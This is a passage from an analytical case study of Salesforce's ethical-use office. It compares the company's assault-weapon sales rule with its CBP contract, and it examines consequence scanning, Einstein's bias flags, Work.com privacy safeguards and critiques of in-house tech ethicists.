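| Question | Assault-weapon sales | CBP contract |
|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | The software completes the sale, but a buyer must then misuse the weapon. | The software helps to hire and pay agents, but the government decides what they do. The role of Service Cloud is unclear. |
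| Conflict with values | Strong on safety, though most buyers harm nobody. | Strong on equality and human rights if the agency's conduct counts, weak if only the use of the software does. |
| Effect of acting | Small: retailers can change supplier at a price, and buyers can go to another shop. | Small if Salesforce leaves, perhaps larger if it stays and sets conditions. |
| Law and politics | The sales are legal in much of the US, and a ban would anger some conservatives. | CBP follows an elected government, though a court ordered it to stop the separations. Other federal contracts could be at risk. |
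| Other companies | Shopify had a similar ban, and Walmart had stopped selling such rifles. | Accenture and Microsoft were also selling to immigration agencies. |

The weapons and immigration cases are similar in that Salesforce supplies a tool, its customer uses the tool lawfully, and somebody else does the harm later. Salesforce could not easily treat recruitment as unrelated to what CBP did, although hiring an agent is arguably further from a family separation than selling a rifle is from a shooting. In the company's own announcement of the deal, CBP's head of human resources described new technology as "a tool for accomplishing their mission".

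The clearest difference, in the last row, is that Salesforce had a competitor's policy to follow on weapons but none on border enforcement. That precedent makes the weapons rule easier to defend to shareholders, but it is a poor moral reason for treating the two cases differently. The question about effectiveness also points to a middle option, which was to keep the CBP contract but restrict what the agency could do with the software.

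### Types of use or revenue?

Salesforce's procedure may partly explain the different outcomes. According to the case study, the office should consider problems "not on a customer-by-customer basis but at a product policy level". The weapons clause fits this approach because it names no retailer and applies worldwide, whereas the 2018 letter was mainly about one customer. General rules tell customers in advance what they may not do, and they make it harder to punish whichever customer is in the news.

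But a rule about a type of use can also apply to a government agency. Futurum lists racial profiling among the uses that Salesforce already prohibited in 2019. The company could also have banned the use of its products to separate children from their parents. If Benioff was right that CBP was not using them for this, the ban would not have cost Salesforce any business. Employees have also asked for general limits, in the last paragraph of the 2018 letter and again in 2026. The procedure explains the form of the office's rules, but not why it has no rule on immigration enforcement.

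Salesforce's July 2025 policy forbids customers to use its services to manage private, for-profit prisons or detention centres in the United States as the primary operator. The definition includes people held while they await an administrative proceeding, which would cover many detained migrants. A company that used Salesforce to run a detention centre for ICE would therefore break the rule, but ICE itself would not. The weapons clause similarly exempts sales to the state, since it applies only to sales to private citizens.

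Critics think the simpler explanation is money. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Theiling of the Techbro Mind*, a blog post about the offer to ICE, blamed "greed and Fox News" for Benioff's behaviour. CBP was the bigger customer in the long run. Its $100.7 million over three and a half years comes to nearly $30 million a year, some of which went to contractors, compared with the roughly $1 million Camping World was spending on e-commerce software.

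Yet $30 million is only about 0.14 per cent of the $21.3 billion that AFSC gives as Salesforce's revenue for 2020. And when Benioff first refused to reconsider the contract, the CBP award from that March was worth $836,000, less than Camping World's estimated annual bill. (CBP bought the $48 million of licences later that year, so Salesforce may already have been expecting them.)

The argument is stronger when applied to the federal government as a whole. By 2021 Salesforce was authorised to supply 55 federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner describes the government as its biggest customer, with contracts worth billions. In its 2025 earnings report, the company acknowledged the risks of relying on government contracts, according to a New York Times article quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money. A rule against one agency could have made the others wonder whether they were next. The weapons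 rule, by contrast, put only a few retailers' business at risk and let their existing contracts run out first.

This fits the pattern of decisions better than the distinction between uses and customers does, but the evidence is circumstantial, since no published document shows an executive weighing federal revenue against a proposed rule. Benioff's own opinions would also explain much of the pattern. He wanted the AR-15 banned and said he was proud of the people who worked for CBP, so in both cases his views matched the company's commercial interests. The two came closest to conflict in June 2018, when he condemned the family separations but kept the contract.

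## Building ethics review into products, 2019 to 2021

The rules on weapons and bots limited what customers could do with software Salesforce had already built. Goldman also wanted product teams to look for possible harms while they were still building a product, an approach the company calls Ethics by Design. Kathy Baxter's ethical AI practice, which dated from 2016, already worked this way.

### Baxter's ethical AI practice

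Baxter was a user experience researcher when Salesforce introduced Einstein, its brand of AI features that make predictions and recommendations in its other products. She began helping the Einstein teams identify ethical risks, and in 2018 she wrote a job description for a full-time role doing this, according to Salesforce. Richard Socher, the company's chief scientist, asked Benioff to create the post, and Baxter became Architect of Ethical AI Practice.

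In Salesforce's *Creating the World We Want* (2019), published the month Goldman started, Baxter warned that a company's first ethics specialist would probably get "lots of nodding heads" and then "radio silence" when it came to resources. Her remedy was to attach ethics to procedures that engineers already followed. Salesforce's developers work in short cycles called sprints, with one list of conditions to meet before starting a sprint and another to meet before declaring it finished. A group of engineers had added questions about ethical use to both lists.

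Baxter still relied on former colleagues to recommend her to other teams, which then invited her to advise them. In a guide to how such programmes develop, Salesforce (2024) described reviews by a lone ethics expert as "often ad-hoc" and limited to people who already believed in the idea. The teams that most needed a review therefore probably did not ask for one.

### Consequence scanning

Goldman's office took its best-known method from Doteveryone, a British think tank that campaigned for responsible technology. Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning*, which came out in 2019, is a guide to running a workshop when a team first conceives a product, when it plans the product's development and when it creates a new feature. The participants answer three questions:

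1. What consequences, intended and unintended, could the product or feature have?
2. Which of the positive ones does the team want to focus on?
3. Which ones does it want to mitigate?

Salesforce teaches its own version of consequence scanning in *Plan a Consequence Scanning Workshop*. A facilitator runs the session with a product manager or team leader and colleagues from different roles. Before they meet, the participants list the intended consequences of one feature. They then place these on a grid that separates intended from unintended consequences, and positive ones from those that need mitigating.

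The facilitator uses prompts to help participants think of less obvious consequences. For instance, an app that lets strangers lend each other goods could become a tool for money laundering. Participants sort these consequences into three groups. "Act" is for consequences the team can control, "influence" is for those it can only press others to deal with, and "monitor" is for those beyond its reach, such as changes in the political climate. Participants vote with sticky notes on which consequences to encourage or mitigate, and managers take the results to a separate meeting, where they become engineering tasks or changes to the product plan.

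The session can take as little as 45 minutes, according to Salesforce's *Incorporate Ethics by Design Concepts*, which calls the interruption "productive friction". The team leaves with a list of consequences and the names of people who should act on them, but without a decision on whether to release the feature.

The method needs few resources and no specialist knowledge, so a large company can use it widely. But a group can only list the harms it thinks of, and the method doesn't require the people a product might hurt to take part. It would also have done little to settle the dispute over the border agency. Engineers working on Service Cloud could have written down "an agency uses this in border enforcement", but they had no control over who bought the product, so they would have had to file it under "influence" and raise it with the executives, as the 650 employees did in June 2018.

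It is unclear how many teams used consequence scanning. In August 2020 Salesforce claimed that all product teams had adopted it. But two years later the World Economic Forum case study described the office as encouraging product leaders to include ethics in their teams' goals. One example was submitting a feature for an Ethics by Design review, which suggests that not every feature had to go through one.

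### What changed in the products

The clearest example of a resulting feature is in Einstein Discovery, which builds predictions from a customer's own data. If a bank uses it to predict which applicants will repay a loan, the bank's administrator can mark fields such as age, race or gender as "sensitive". Leaving race out of the model is not enough, because in the United States a person's ZIP code often indicates their race. Einstein therefore flags other fields that correlate strongly with the sensitive ones, and the administrator decides whether to exclude them too.

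Salesforce leaves the choice to the customer because the same field can be harmless in one setting and discriminatory in another. A college with a duty to admit students from its own state has a good reason to look at ZIP codes. But a bank can read the warning and use ZIP codes anyway. The check also seems to work only when the data includes the sensitive field, so a bank that kept no record of its applicants' race would get no warning about ZIP codes. Salesforce gave no figures for how often customers acted on the warnings.

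Other changes went beyond a warning. The ethics staff worked with the team behind Einstein's marketing tools to target people by their interests and behaviour instead of their demographic group. Advertising make-up only to women, for example, misses men and non-binary people who wear it. But shopping behaviour can be a good indicator of gender, so this change may have made the bias subtler without removing it. In Education Cloud, a product for schools and universities, Salesforce let students choose which personal information to show to different instructors. The last of these three changes is the most interesting because it gave some control to the people the data was about.

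### Work.com

During the pandemic, the office faced a harder case, a product sold to employers that handled their workers' health data. In May 2020 Salesforce announced Work.com, a set of tools for reopening workplaces safely. It included health surveys, shift scheduling, contact tracing and a "Command Center" that brought the data together, according to Mining Weekly's *Salesforce announces Work.com to help businesses and communities safely reopen*.

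Rob Katz, a senior director of the office, said its staff worked with the Work.com teams during development and identified two main dangers. Employers might misuse the software to discriminate against workers by race, gender or disability, and health information might reach people who had no need to see it. The dangers are connected because a health survey can reveal a disability to a manager who would not otherwise have known about it.

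The best-documented safeguards concern privacy. Salesforce (2020) said that contact tracing relied on questionnaires, did not collect data automatically and let people choose what to answer. Salesforce's *Privacy and Ethical Use Principles Guiding our COVID-19 Response* (2020) called for products that kept data only as long as necessary, let users delete it securely and restricted access to a defined group.

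Some of this protection depended on the employer. In its June 2020 explanation of the principles, Salesforce only "strongly recommends" that customers set up the Command Center apart from their main Salesforce system, advice that a customer could apparently ignore. Katz, however, said "we also partitioned sensitive data", as if Salesforce had built the separation into the product. The questionnaires were voluntary, but a worker was not very free to refuse if a manager wanted the answers before letting anyone back into the building. Katz also said that the team had designed safeguards against discrimination, but did not describe any.

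There is very little outside evidence that the safeguards worked. Route Fifty's *Cloud CRM enlisted in COVID contact tracing* (2020) reported that some US states were using Salesforce's platform to trace contacts, which doesn't show that the technology protected people. The columnist Gene Marks asked whether Work.com violated employees' privacy, but accepted that reopening safely meant collecting data and monitoring staff. Neither tested the software, and no independent audit of it appears to be public. The office clearly took part in the design, but it is unknown whether this made workers any safer from discrimination or exposure.

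### The move to the product organisation

Sometime after Goldman's appointment, Salesforce moved the office out of Tony Prophet's Office of Equality and into Product Strategy and Operations, part of the organisation that builds and markets the company's software. It also brought Baxter's ethical AI practice and the staff working on accessibility and inclusive design under Goldman. The combined group was called Ethical and Inclusive Products.

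The exact date of the move is uncertain. The World Economic Forum timeline lists it after Goldman's hiring but gives no month or year, and an accompanying chart shows the new arrangement in place in 2021. The combined team was using its new name by November 2021, when it published *Build with Intention*, a public toolkit that adapted consequence scanning to cover accessibility and inclusion. In August 2020 Salesforce still described the office as a partner of the product teams. This is weak evidence that the move came in late 2020 or 2021, because a unit inside the product organisation could be described the same way.

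The office gained a regular role in the product teams' planning. Everyone at Salesforce, from Benioff down, writes a document of goals and measures that the whole company can read, and Goldman's staff helped product leaders add specific ethics commitments to theirs. A team might promise to publish a "model card", which explains how an AI model works and where it may fail, or to test whether a model performed equally well for people of different ages and genders. The office also ran a session in the compulsory training for new technology, marketing and product staff. The session reached 4,900 people in about two years.

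Some projects needed this access to engineers. In one, teams replaced thousands of uses of terms such as "master", which many people associate with slavery, in the company's code and technical documents. An office with no connection to engineering would have struggled to get this done.

The loss of independence is harder to measure. The office had never been independent of Salesforce, but under Prophet its staff had worked outside the organisation whose products they assessed, and after the move they worked within it. Katz later became a vice-president of product management for responsible AI and technology, his title at the time of LRN's podcast interview *Can vs. Should*. A product manager has more say over a product than an outside adviser, but also more reason to want it to ship.

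Goldman could still reach senior leaders without going through the product managers. According to the World Economic Forum, her staff reviewed progress every quarter with the company's top executives and met with the board's Privacy and Ethical Use Committee. The move was probably worthwhile for problems such as biased predictions or inaccessible software, which engineers can fix and have little reason to defend. It did not help the office turn away customers, and it put most of the staff to work on questions that did not involve doing so.

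### Can a company employ its own critics?

By then, journalists and researchers were asking whether company ethicists could achieve much. In early 2020 the journalist Linda Kinstler interviewed Goldman for an article about them in Protocol, a technology news site. getAbstract's *Ethicists were hired to save tech's soul. Will anyone let them?*, a summary of the article, calls Goldman's mandate "vaguely defined" and concludes that at technology companies "ethical outcomes are optional". "Optional" is a fair description of consequence scanning, which requires a team to discuss a harm but not to prevent it, though it is less fair to the acceptable use policy, which is binding.

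Kinstler also spoke to Don Heider, the head of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. According to the center's *Ethicists Were Hired to Save Tech's Soul. Will Anyone Let Them?*, Heider said ordinary employees were more open to ethics than senior executives. The history of the border agency contract fits his remark well.

The most detailed criticism came from *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), which drew on interviews with 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at large technology companies. The paper called these people "ethics owners" and found that they worked within three assumptions common in the industry: that talented insiders are the right people to solve a problem, that the solution will be technical, and that it must not hurt profits. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it.

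Metcalf and colleagues worried that checklists and software tools would give an "illusion of completion", so that a team would think it had dealt with ethics once it had followed the procedure. They cited research on banks' chief risk officers, a comparison Rob Enderle had also made in 2018, as a warning that such procedures can backfire. They did not accuse ethics owners of bad faith. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), Ben Green took a similar view of the wider movement, arguing that companies were absorbing ethics into their existing incentives.

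Much of this applies to Salesforce. Its workshops rely on employees to foresee harms, Einstein's flags are a technical answer to discrimination, and the office has no published power to stop a profitable sale. Yet the company's ethics staff shared some of the worry. Goldman liked to say that ethics "is not a checklist, it's a mindset". A partial procedure can still be worth having. A bank warned about ZIP codes is better placed than one that never thought about them, even if both then feel they have done their duty.

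In her interview with Kinstler, Goldman answered the doubts by comparing ethics to computer security. Viruses and worms took the industry by surprise in the 1980s, and companies had to develop new ways of dealing with them. Now, she said in Salesforce's *On Ethics and Ethicists in Today’s Tech Arena*, nobody would ship a major product without "red-teaming it", or having people attack it to find its weaknesses. She thought ethics was at a similarly early stage and needed both tools and shared norms. How to spread those norms through the industry was, she said, "the billion-dollar question".

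The comparison with security is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the work because it is new and incomplete. Early security work was patchy too, and it became routine partly because specialists kept pushing for it. The comparison also explains why Goldman put so much effort into training. But *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020) pointed to a difficulty with spreading norms this way, which is that technology companies are good at solutions that work at scale, while ethical harms depend on particular circumstances. For example, only someone who knows what a prediction is for can tell whether it is wrong to use the ZIP code.

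A bigger difference is that a software company and its customers both want to keep hackers out. With Work.com, the customer was the employer who might misuse the data, and with CBP, employees objected to the customer's own conduct. Ethics sometimes requires refusing a sale, which better security rarely does. Goldman told Kinstler that very few of these issues had a clear answer and that much depended on "which values are you holding up highest", a question security teams seldom have to settle before they fix a bug.

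### The office in 2026

The office now works largely on AI, including "agents" that carry out tasks for customers with limited supervision. Salesforce says it tests AI systems before launch and lists red teaming among its methods, so that part of Goldman's comparison has come true. It still lists the advisory council and the acceptable use policy. The board committee it lists is the Cybersecurity and Privacy Committee. This is probably the Privacy and Ethical Use Committee of 2022, renamed without "ethical use", but Salesforce does not confirm that there.
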